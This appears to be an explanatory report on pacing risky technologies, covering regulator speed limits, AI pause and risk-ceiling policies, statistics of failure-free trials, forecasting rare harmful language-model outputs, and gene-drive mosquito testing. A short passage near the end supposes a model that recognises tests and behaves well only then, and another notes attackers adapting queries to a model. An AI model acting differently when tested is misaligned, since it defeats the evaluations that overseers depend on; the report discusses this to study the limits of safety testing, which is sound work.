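The quota guards against a developer continuing on weak evidence of safety. If a harm is rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, each experiment that passes without disaster makes the developer only slightly more optimistic. That may be enough for the developer to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard quota, the regulator's losses in such a case can be arbitrarily large.

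In the 2024 model, the limit moves only if the regulator learns something. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds the passage of time, so people can learn both by doing and by waiting. The two kinds of learning can interact. For example, a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a brief large launch nor a long small trial would reveal it.

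The regulator wants the highest guaranteed value of

E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ)]

where ℓₜ is the scale of the technology at time t, μₜ is the current belief that it is beneficial, β is the weight on each later period relative to the one before, and V is the value to society. The guarantee has to hold for everything the developer might know beyond what the regulator knows. It also has to hold for a range of developers who feel society's losses less than society does, or who gain more than their share. Scale can never go down, so ℓₜ is at least as large as the scale in the previous period.

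The first theorem is that an adaptive speed limit gives the best possible guarantee. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The developer may stay below the cap without penalty but may never exceed it, and the regulator updates the cap as it learns.

If the developer knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better for the regulator than running the technology directly, so no rule can guarantee more than direct control would achieve. The developer's private knowledge never makes the result worse. A developer who stays below the cap gives up immediate gains to keep the option of remaining small if bad news arrives. Society loses at least as much as the developer from a harmful technology, so it benefits at least as much from this caution.

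The second theorem concerns whether a regulator will keep to its rule. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Other rules with the same guarantee have the same cap but add payments below it, some of which would reward the developer for moving towards the cap. The regulator could later improve the result by flattening those payments, because the developer would then sometimes stop earlier. A promise to keep them is therefore not credible.

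The 2026 model omits the fixed fee used in 2024, probably because its objective counts only the technology's effects and not the tax revenue. Its "robust" guarantee protects only against the regulator misjudging what the developer knows. The cap still depends on the regulator's own estimate of how likely and how large the harm is.

Being unable to reduce a technology's scale is different from having an error that spreads. In the 2026 model, harm is zero at zero scale and rises smoothly from there, so a technology stuck at 1% of full scale does little damage. But the mathematics allows the rise to be very steep. If the first small step did nearly all the harm, the regulator's own best path would change from a speed limit to a moratorium that lasted until waiting had provided enough reassurance. The regulator would then scale up quickly, since further steps would add little danger. The 2024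 model does not cover this case because it assumes that the expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. A harm that arrives all at once makes the payoff drop at the first step and perhaps recover later.

### When the worst error is total from the start

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction, a harm that cannot happen on a small scale, people should accept in return for faster economic growth. Acemoglu and Lensman, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that the answer depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and on whether the wellbeing that consumption can bring has an upper limit.

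How much risk people should accept from AI depends heavily on how fast wellbeing rises with consumption. Suppose people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, and AI would either make them ten times richer or kill everyone. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, becoming ten times richer adds 2.3 to the 6, and people should accept a risk of up to 2.3/8.3, or 28%. If it rises more slowly, as 1 − 1/consumption, the gain is only 0.9 and the limit is 13%. If AI would instead make people infinitely rich, they should accept any risk short of certain death in the logarithmic case, but the limit in the other case rises only to 14%. Evidence about AI can't settle which case is right, because they differ in how much people value being very rich.

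In Jones's model, nobody learns anything about the danger. A cautious first step helps only if it lowers the probability of extinction, because it cannot make extinction less severe.

The economist Li Gan, who should not be confused with Joshua Gans, also begins with a total harm, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but lets developers do something about it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides the danger into two parts, following a distinction Nick Bostrom drew in 2014. One is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. The other is the danger per step of training a more capable one. At any moment the chance of catastrophe per month is

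[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is capability, h is the danger per month, k is the danger per unit of capability gained, and S is the accumulated knowledge from safety research. Without safety research, the total over the whole climb from F = 0 to F = 1 is

∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where t′(F) is the time spent at each level. Speed appears only in the first integral. A slower developer spends longer at every level and so adds danger per month, but takes the same steps and so faces the same danger per step.

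For example, suppose a developer takes two steps, each with a hazard of 0.05, and after each step spends six months with a model that carries a hazard of 0.01 a month. The total hazard is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22, which is a 20% chance of catastrophe. At half the speed, the total is 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34, or 29%. Slowing down raises the risk unless the developer uses the extra time to reduce the hazards. If safety research in that time halved every hazard, the total would fall to 0.17, or 16%.

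Biologists also face both kinds of danger. A laboratory that keeps gene-drive mosquitoes in cages risks an escape every month. The first open release is a step, and waiting a year does not by itself make it less dangerous, though running contained tests during that year may.

### Learning first and developing later

Gan applied the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the scenario takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In Gan's version, three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

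A regulator promises to keep the combined hazard from three companies at or below about 0.05 a month, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months, since a rival might otherwise take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's monthly hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months in total, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as this, no policy could keep both promises.

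Gan prefers a policy of learning first, in which the developer pauses development for 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original 18-month development schedule, a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the same development work takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, and nearly all the rest can still go to safety.

This policy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the scenario. At 69%, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services and receive nothing until month 30. Gan leaves open whether another policy would work at productivity levels between 57% and 69%.

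These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan inferred the amount from the group's opinion that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. On this assumption, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. Other forecasts are much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Starting from a lower figure leaves the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

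The ceiling alone also gives little protection. A developer who stayed exactly at it for 30 months would run a 77% risk, slightly more than at full speed. The 8% risk comes from a policy that stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Learning first also requires a starting model that is already under the ceiling, because the developer has that model throughout the 12 months and begins with no safety knowledge. If the model already had a high monthly probability of causing the catastrophe, the risk would exceed the ceiling from the first day. Gan assumes that the danger starts very low and rises steeply with capability, so there is a benefit to stopping while capability is still low.

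### The pacing rules compared

The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways to slow a leading developer, and Gan modelled them along with variants. The first pauses capability research and gives all computing power to customers. In Gan's variant, the freed computing power goes to safety research instead. The second sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, 70% and 25% in the group's example. The third lets capability research use only models that are some months old. The fourth is the ceiling on monthly risk.

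To compare the rules below, Gan set each to use about a year of delay, then varied how safety research works in ten ways.

| Rule | Restriction | Change in catastrophe risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|
| Minimum shares | Floors for customers and safety research | −15 to −71 |
| Pause with safety research | Capability research stops and safety research gets its computing power | −21 to −68 |
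| Older research models | Capability research cannot use the newest model | +12 to −36 |
| Risk ceiling | Development slows when danger reaches a cap | +24 to −74 |

The minimum shares and the pause lowered the risk in every version because they move computing power into safety research early. The ceiling can do better than either, but it can also do harm, and the delay it requires is not fixed. Staying under the ceiling takes 12 months of delay if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 if it is half as productive, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. The other rules fix the dates in advance but leave the risk uncertain.

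If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and the use of older models raises it by 16.8, because both add months without adding protection. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power continues to grow during the pause and the developer later spends less time at each dangerous level. That benefit depends on the assumption that catching up quickly does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the pause could raise the risk instead.

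A developer can also take computing power from customers to do more safety research without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found that doing this early lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of their services during the 18 months. This approach removes much less risk than learning first, but every capability arrives on time, which matters if a rival is close behind.

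### When a pause is worth most

Whether another month of pause is worthwhile depends on a comparison that Gan traces to earlier work by Damon Binder and to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The value of the month is

m × A − w

where m is the protection a month of safety research adds, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of standing still for a month with the current model. At the start of the scenario this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.12. As development goes on, A shrinks and w grows. The value turns negative just before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the climb remains to be protected.

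That calculation favours an early pause, but it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. In Bostrom's model, which has several phases, a later pause can be worth more. More capable AI systems may make safety research more productive, and findings about an early system may not apply to its successors.

Gan tested both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety. If productivity is constant and knowledge lasts, the best time to pause is at the start, which lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. The start is still best if productivity triples over the period but knowledge lasts. The best date moves substantially, to month 9, only if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge also becomes useless. Even then, waiting lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

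A ceiling on monthly risk can leave very little choice about when to start a pause. In the version where productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, a ceiling of 0.15 a month permits a 12-month pause only if it begins between month 13.5 and month 15.8. Earlier pauses do not produce enough lasting protection for the final models, and later ones begin after development has exceeded the ceiling. At the scenario's own ceiling of about 0.05, no starting date works for such a pause. A developer who plans to wait for better safety research therefore has to recognise a window of about ten weeks while capability is rising quickly, and runs some risk of the full catastrophe in every month before it.

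## What failure-free trials show about rare disasters

Economists who model staged release usually assume the planner knows the chance that a trial will reveal a danger. For a rare danger, that chance can be very small. A flaw that causes harm once in 100,000 uses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a pilot of 10,000 uses, and the pilot would need about 230,000 uses to have a 90% chance of catching it. A pilot of a fairly safe product will therefore often end with no failures, and the developer then has to judge how strongly this result supports the product's safety.

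### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a disastrous complication.

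After 10,000 failure-free trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows an expected 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower that limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses, a developer would need 30 million failure-free trials.

Based only on the count from the 1,090 mosquitoes tested after the sterile-male release in Bana, up to 0.28% of the population could carry the added gene, or about 275 mosquitoes in a population of 100,000.

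The figure 3/n is an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have been unlikely, but it may be far lower, or zero. Drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in the trials and that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make such side effects look more common than they are.

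When the acceptable failure rate is very low, the rule requires very long trials, as it does for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. According to Strigini (2021), 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

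### When small errors warn of large ones

The rule of three does not account for the size of failures. Many products have small failures during a trial, and a developer may hope to use these to estimate how bad a large one could be. Whether this works depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as their size increases.

The Pareto distribution is a simple way to describe this. If the smallest incident does 1 unit of harm, the chance that an incident does more than x units is

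x^(−α)

where a larger exponent α makes big incidents rarer. When α is above 1, the average harm is α/(α − 1), and incidents larger than x account for a share x^(1 − α) of all expected harm. The typical largest of n incidents is about n^(1/α), the size that one incident in n exceeds. Putting this in place of x gives the share of expected harm that comes from incidents larger than the typical largest so far:

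n^(−(1 − 1/α))

| | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average harm per incident | 11 | 1.5 |
| Typical largest of 100 incidents | 66 | 4.6 |
| Share of expected harm from larger incidents | 66% | 5% |
| Average harm if the trial limits each incident to 50 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

If the exponent is 3 and a developer has recorded 100 incidents, little of the expected harm comes from incidents larger than any the developer is likely to have seen. If the exponent is 1.1, about two-thirds of it does. Recording more incidents reduces that share very slowly, and the developer would need to record about 200 trillion to bring it down to 5%.

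A small trial limits the harm from a local error, but this also keeps large incidents out of the record, so the trial can underestimate the harm of full release. In the last row of the table, with an exponent of 1.1, the average harm estimated from the trial is 4.2, while the average under full release would be 11.

A developer can try to estimate the exponent from the small incidents and extrapolate to larger ones, but 100 incidents determine an exponent of 1.1 only to within about 0.2. That range includes values below 1, for which the average harm is infinite, and values above 1.3, for which larger incidents contribute only about a third of the total. The extrapolation also assumes that large incidents have the same causes as small ones.

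Small errors are a useful warning of large ones when the large errors are bigger or more frequent versions of the small ones, and when errors become rapidly rarer as they get larger. They are much less useful if a few extreme events cause most of the harm or if the worst error has a different cause. For example, a hundred minor bugs in a chatbot are weak evidence about whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

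### Adding what people know before the trial

A developer usually knows something about the risk before a trial starts. Bayesian statistics can represent this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and then update it with the trial's results. The prior makes little difference if the trial produces many failures, but it can largely determine the estimated failure rate if there are none.

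Some statisticians think people should put everything they know into the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that priors meant to contain no information can lead to conflicting recommendations, and that cautious 95% limits can lead to bad decisions later. For example, if a new treatment has no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 1% because the trial is so small. A regulator who treated that limit as the actual risk would reject the new treatment in favour of an old one with a known failure rate of 0.5%, even if everything known about the new treatment suggested that it was much safer.

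Few people can justify a complete prior. Someone might have good grounds for being 90% confident that a failure rate is below some target, but no grounds for dividing that 90% among all the rates below it. In conservative Bayesian inference, analysts specify only the part of the prior they can defend, then use the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with that part.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to self-driving cars. The assessor begins with confidence θ that the car meets an engineering target ε, and wants to show that its death rate is no higher than a less demanding limit p. After n miles without a death, the lowest justifiable confidence is

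θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This formula comes from the worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. That prior puts the car's death rate right at the target if the car meets it, and just above p if it doesn't. Among cars that miss the target, one with a rate just above p is likely to keep a clean record longest before the problem shows.

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and the target, ε, at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two because its method ignores prior confidence. However many miles the car drives without a death, the assessor cannot justify claiming a death rate below ε, having given no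 reason to believe that the car could do better than the target.

Deaths during testing greatly increase the miles the conservative method requires. In one example with 43 deaths and a slightly stricter limit, the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires about 79 billion even with 90% initial confidence.

Much therefore depends on whether that initial 90% is sound. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong a safety assessment can be. In a talk the following year, Strigini (2025) used a short calculation to show what such doubt does to a claim of very low risk. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in 10 million, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure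 is one in 100. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or one in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so making the original figure even smaller would achieve almost nothing. A developer who wants to lower the overall risk has to find out whether the reasoning behind the analysis is right.

### Letting each stage justify the next

Most developers need to know whether they can go on to the next stage, and don't have to prove at the outset that a product will be safe for its whole life. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to work out how large that stage can be.

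Their simplest version starts with a probability P that the product has no dangerous flaw at all. After T uses without a mishap, the developer plans kT more. If the product does have a flaw that causes a mishap with probability q per use, the chance that the next stage will be clean is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

Nobody knows q, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that makes this chance smallest. A flaw with a high q would probably have caused a failure already, and one with a very low q would probably not cause one during the next stage either, so the worst value is in between. For a long series of uses, the result depends only on P and on k, the size of the next stage relative to everything before it.

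| Next stage as a multiple of all past use | P needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A developer who is 82% sure that the product has no flaw, and who wants a 95% chance of no failures in the next stage, can double the total number of uses with each stage. Going from 1,000 uses to 10 million then takes 14 stages. The risk of failure may be as high as 5% in any one stage, but it cannot exceed 18% across all of them, because there is an 82% chance that the product has no flaw and so will never fail. When the next stage is a hundred times larger, as in the last row, past use contributes so little that the developer needs almost as much confidence before the trial as the trial is supposed to provide.

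Bishop and colleagues also describe a test fleet of self-driving cars whose developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is acceptably low and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap in each period. Under these figures, the next stage can be three times as large as all past use. The developer runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, a total of 13 car-months. If there are no mishaps, this justifies another 39 car-months, enough to keep the nine cars on the road for 4.3 months.

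A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If k is 5, one failure-free year lets the maker of a fixed fleet be confident for five more years, but the maker of a fleet that adds cars at a steady rate can be confident for only about a year and a half. If such a fleet has operated for five years without failure and its maker opens a second factory that builds the same cars at the same rate, the period for which the maker can be confident immediately falls from 7.2 years to 5.8.

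In this method, a single mishap wipes out all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe car should have no serious accidents. It becomes unreasonable once millions of the cars are sold, since even a safe model will eventually be involved in a serious accident. They also doubt anyone could be very confident that such a complex car has no flaws. The method suits a driverless truck in a mine much better.

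The method also limits only the chance of a mishap, regardless of how severe it would be. A 5% risk of one crash may be acceptable at each stage, but a 5% risk of a worldwide epidemic would not be. If each use has its own small chance of starting an error that spreads, a stage with fewer uses lowers the risk. It may not lower the risk if the danger lies in the design itself, as with a gene drive that will spread from any successful release.

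### New conditions and incomplete records

These methods assume that the next stage will resemble the last one. Staged releases often break this assumption by design, because the next stage may be in another city or climate.

Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and was about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the old record counts in full, so the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million miles without a death in the new city. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. The requirement can be higher in the second city because the assessor no longer starts with 90% confidence that the car meets its target, and believes only that the new city is probably no more dangerous.

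In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much winter driving counts towards a claim about the same car in summer. Their assessor starts out 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter and 80% sure that the car meets its target in each season. For this assessor, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. Adding them to 200 failure-free summer scenarios raises confidence in the summer claim from 84% to 90%, and more winter driving would add little. The exact figures depend on the assessor's starting beliefs, but most of the old evidence adds little even when the new conditions are probably easier.

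A log may show that a car's safety monitor failed, but not whether it braked when there was no danger or didn't brake when there was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that assessors who make cautious assumptions about such missing details can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Even a detailed log may not show what kind of failure occurred. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Investigators have to reconstruct what the car and other road users would have done if the monitor had not braked, usually by simulation. A developer planning a staged release should therefore decide what to record before the first stage begins, since some details can't be recovered later.

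### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models have an advantage over carmakers because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times and measure how close it comes to a harmful answer, even if it never gives one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these near misses to predict failures in much larger deployments.

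They began with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. They converted this to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line. If one query in n scores above ψ(n), then

ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

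where a is negative. (The paper prints −b in the second formula, which does not follow from the first.) Jones and colleagues estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in a small test, extended the line to a larger n, and converted the score back into a probability.

Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The formula then predicts a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about once in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer.

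Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. For 900 queries without a failure, the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 300 failures in 90,000, and doesn't show whether the real number is closer to 300 or zero.

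The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, so a developer who relied on its forecasts would need a safety margin. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger. Most of the better method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some errors were so large that the average across all sizes was a factor of about 50.

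Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions. When Jones and colleagues sampled full answers in a smaller experiment, the forecasts remained fairly accurate. However, they never forecast beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, and nobody has tested whether the straight line continues to the billions of queries a popular model answers each day.

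Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked the same question repeatedly. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models, without trying to get round the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the best-performing model, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 18%.

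Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this altered version, and corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer in the estimate. With k samples, the estimated probability is

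(1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

where p(x) and q(x) are the chances that the original and altered models give answer x, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. This was as accurate as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000.

The estimated chance of a harmful answer also depended heavily on a question's exact wording. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 7 million chance of giving a harmful answer. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised this to about one in 700. A developer who tests only one wording of each question can therefore miss most of the danger, even with thousands of samples.

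Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded questions to accurately predict the worst results among the other 70%. Both groups came from the same 309 requests, so this was easier than predicting what the public will ask. The method also needs access to the model's weights and another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge misses a harmful answer, the method counts it as safe.

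### Streaks, attackers and flaws that stay hidden

The rule of three treats every trial as independent, but failures often come in groups. A self-driving car that enters unfamiliar conditions may make several mistakes in a row, and an error that corrupts a program's memory can cause more errors later. If 10,000 trials consist of 100 groups of 100, and the trials within each group succeed or fail together, they provide only 100 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 3%, or from 3,000 to 300,000 failures in 10 million uses. Thousands of mosquitoes released in one village in one season are not independent trials either, because they all experience the same weather.

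Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that their trials are independent. In some cases, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. This can happen because a long run of successes could come from a safe system, or from an unsafe one whose successes and failures both come in long streaks. Isolated failures, each followed by a quick return to normal, are evidence against long streaks. Salako and Zhao also found that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a certain level, failure-free results will eventually make the assessor less confident that the system is safe.

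Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose their queries at random. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst of many queries would be when those queries came from the same source as their test queries. They did not study people who adapt their queries to the model's answers. An attacker who found the worst rewording in the gender example would need hundreds of attempts instead of millions. Developers can update a forecast with queries from real users, but by then some attackers may already have succeeded.

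Perfect test results are less reassuring if a system might behave differently when tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that one in five such models would recognise a test and behave well. Clean tests can rule out the other four-fifths, which reduces the chance of danger from 10% to about 2.2% (0.02/0.92). More tests of the same kind cannot reduce it further. The same limit applies to a modified insect with a harmful trait that appears only outdoors, because cage trials would never reveal it. To get below 2.2%, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

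## Contained tests of engineered organisms

Biologists who test a modified mosquito must trade containment against realism. In a laboratory outside the mosquito's natural range, an escaped insect will find nothing to mate with, but there are also no predators, dry season or neighbouring villages. An outdoor cage in a malarial village is much more realistic, but a torn net could release the mosquitoes. Under the testing pathway that the World Health Organization published in 2014 and revised in 2021, a mosquito moves in steps from the laboratory towards outdoor conditions. The pathway suits most modified mosquitoes well, but with some gene drives the first outdoor test may in effect be the full release.

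### The four phases and who approves them

| Phase | Setting | What developers need to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory, then larger indoor cages | The modification works as designed and looks safe, and models suggest that it would be useful |
| 2 | Outdoor cages, small releases at isolated sites, or both | It still works under natural conditions and among wild mosquitoes |
| 3 | Open releases of growing size, length and complexity | It reduces the mosquitoes' ability to spread disease and, in later trials, reduces infection or illness in people |
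| 4 | Routine use | It stays safe and effective for as long as the programme runs |

WHO asks developers of engineered mosquitoes to set "go" and "no-go" criteria for each step, and expects some developers to repeat a phase after improving the mosquito or the procedure. Phase 2 trials are usually too small to show any effect on disease, so developers often start Phase 3 without knowing whether the mosquitoes will protect people from it.

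The national regulator must approve each phase. It may be a single ministry or a board drawn from several. The research institution's biosafety and ethics committees review the plans first, and regional governments may add requirements. Researchers need consent from the host community and from each person who gives blood samples or household data. Trials that measure disease also need an independent board that reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. For routine use, health officials must also decide whether the mosquitoes are worth their cost compared with bed nets, drugs and other measures.

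Developers should have a well-reasoned case, before they take a gene drive out of the laboratory, that the modified mosquitoes will do no more harm to human health than unmodified ones and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional mosquito control. This comparison is a sensible standard for the amount of harm, but it ignores how long the harm might last. A gene drive may keep spreading after releases end, whereas a programme can stop spraying an insecticide that turns out to be damaging.

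### How a gene drive multiplies

The best-studied gene drives work by homing. In a mosquito with one copy of the drive, an enzyme cuts the matching chromosome at the place where the drive would sit. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive from the other chromosome, so nearly all the mosquito's sperm or eggs carry it. The conversion rate, c, is the share of ordinary copies that homing replaces.

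Suppose that carriers leave a fraction s fewer offspring than other mosquitoes. While the drive is rare, almost every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier. It passes the drive to (1 + c)/2 of its offspring instead of the usual half, so each generation multiplies the frequency of the drive by about

(1 − s)(1 + c)

If a drive reduces the number of offspring by 20% (s = 0.2) and has a conversion rate of 95% (c = 0.95), its frequency grows by a factor of about 1.56 each generation while it is rare. A drive that starts as one copy in 1,000 makes up roughly 8% of copies after ten generations. An ordinary gene with the same effect on offspring has a conversion rate of zero and falls to about a tenth of its starting frequency over the same period. The drive spreads as long as s is below c/(1 + c), which is 49% here, so even a modification that nearly halves the number of offspring can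 spread through a population.

Releasing fewer of these mosquitoes mostly delays the spread of the engineered gene and does little to limit it. With a tenth as many, the gene reaches any given frequency about five generations later (ln 10 / ln 1.56), or five months later if a generation takes a month.

A very small release may die out by chance. If the number of carrier offspring each carrier leaves follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.56, the descendants of one escaped carrier have a 38% chance of dying out. For ten carriers, the chance that all their lines die out is less than one in 10,000. Offspring numbers vary more than this in real mosquitoes, which makes chance extinction more likely, but a laboratory still can't rely on it once more than a few carriers have escaped.

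The formula describes a low-threshold drive, which can spread from low numbers. It does not account for geography or for mosquitoes evolving resistance, either of which could slow or stop the spread.

### The altered pathway

*Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) adapted the 2014 pathway to low-threshold drives, and WHO adopted much of its approach in 2021. The paper borrowed from biological control, in which scientists import a pest's natural enemies. Like gene drives, these animals spread, persist and are hard to remove, so the paper puts the main safety decision where biological control does, before the organisms leave indoor confinement.

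WHO advises regulators to treat even an outdoor cage test as the first stage of a field release if the target species lives in the area, because a few escaped mosquitoes could establish the gene drive there. Outdoor cage tests are therefore optional for these drives. WHO recommends an isolated site for the first open release but acknowledges that isolation cannot guarantee containment.

Stopping a trial normally limits people's exposure to the product. With a self-sustaining gene drive, exposure may continue after the trial stops, and stopping may end only the monitoring. WHO warns against ending a trial without good reason after the first small release, because researchers would then miss the longer-term effects. Funders therefore need to commit money for monitoring before the first release.

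Choosing where to locate the laboratory involves a similar compromise. The main malaria mosquitoes in Africa belong to the *Anopheles gambiae* group, which is found only on that continent, so any that escaped elsewhere would probably not establish a population. But drives meant to stop mosquitoes carrying malaria need to be tested against local strains of the parasite. The stage of the parasite that infects mosquitoes survives only briefly outside the human body, so these tests have to be done where people have malaria. James and colleagues suggest running them first with a version of the mosquito that has no working drive. They also suggest using such a version to train staff at new facilities, since many containment breaches happen because people don't follow procedures.

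### Experiments in cages

In a 2018 experiment that WHO cites, Kyrou and colleagues tested a gene drive that disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with one copy of the drive are fertile, but those with two are sterile and cannot bite. The researchers put 600 mosquitoes in each of two cages, including 150 males with one copy, so the drive made up 12.5% of the copies of the gene. The drive reached every mosquito within seven generations in one cage and eleven in the other, and both populations then collapsed.

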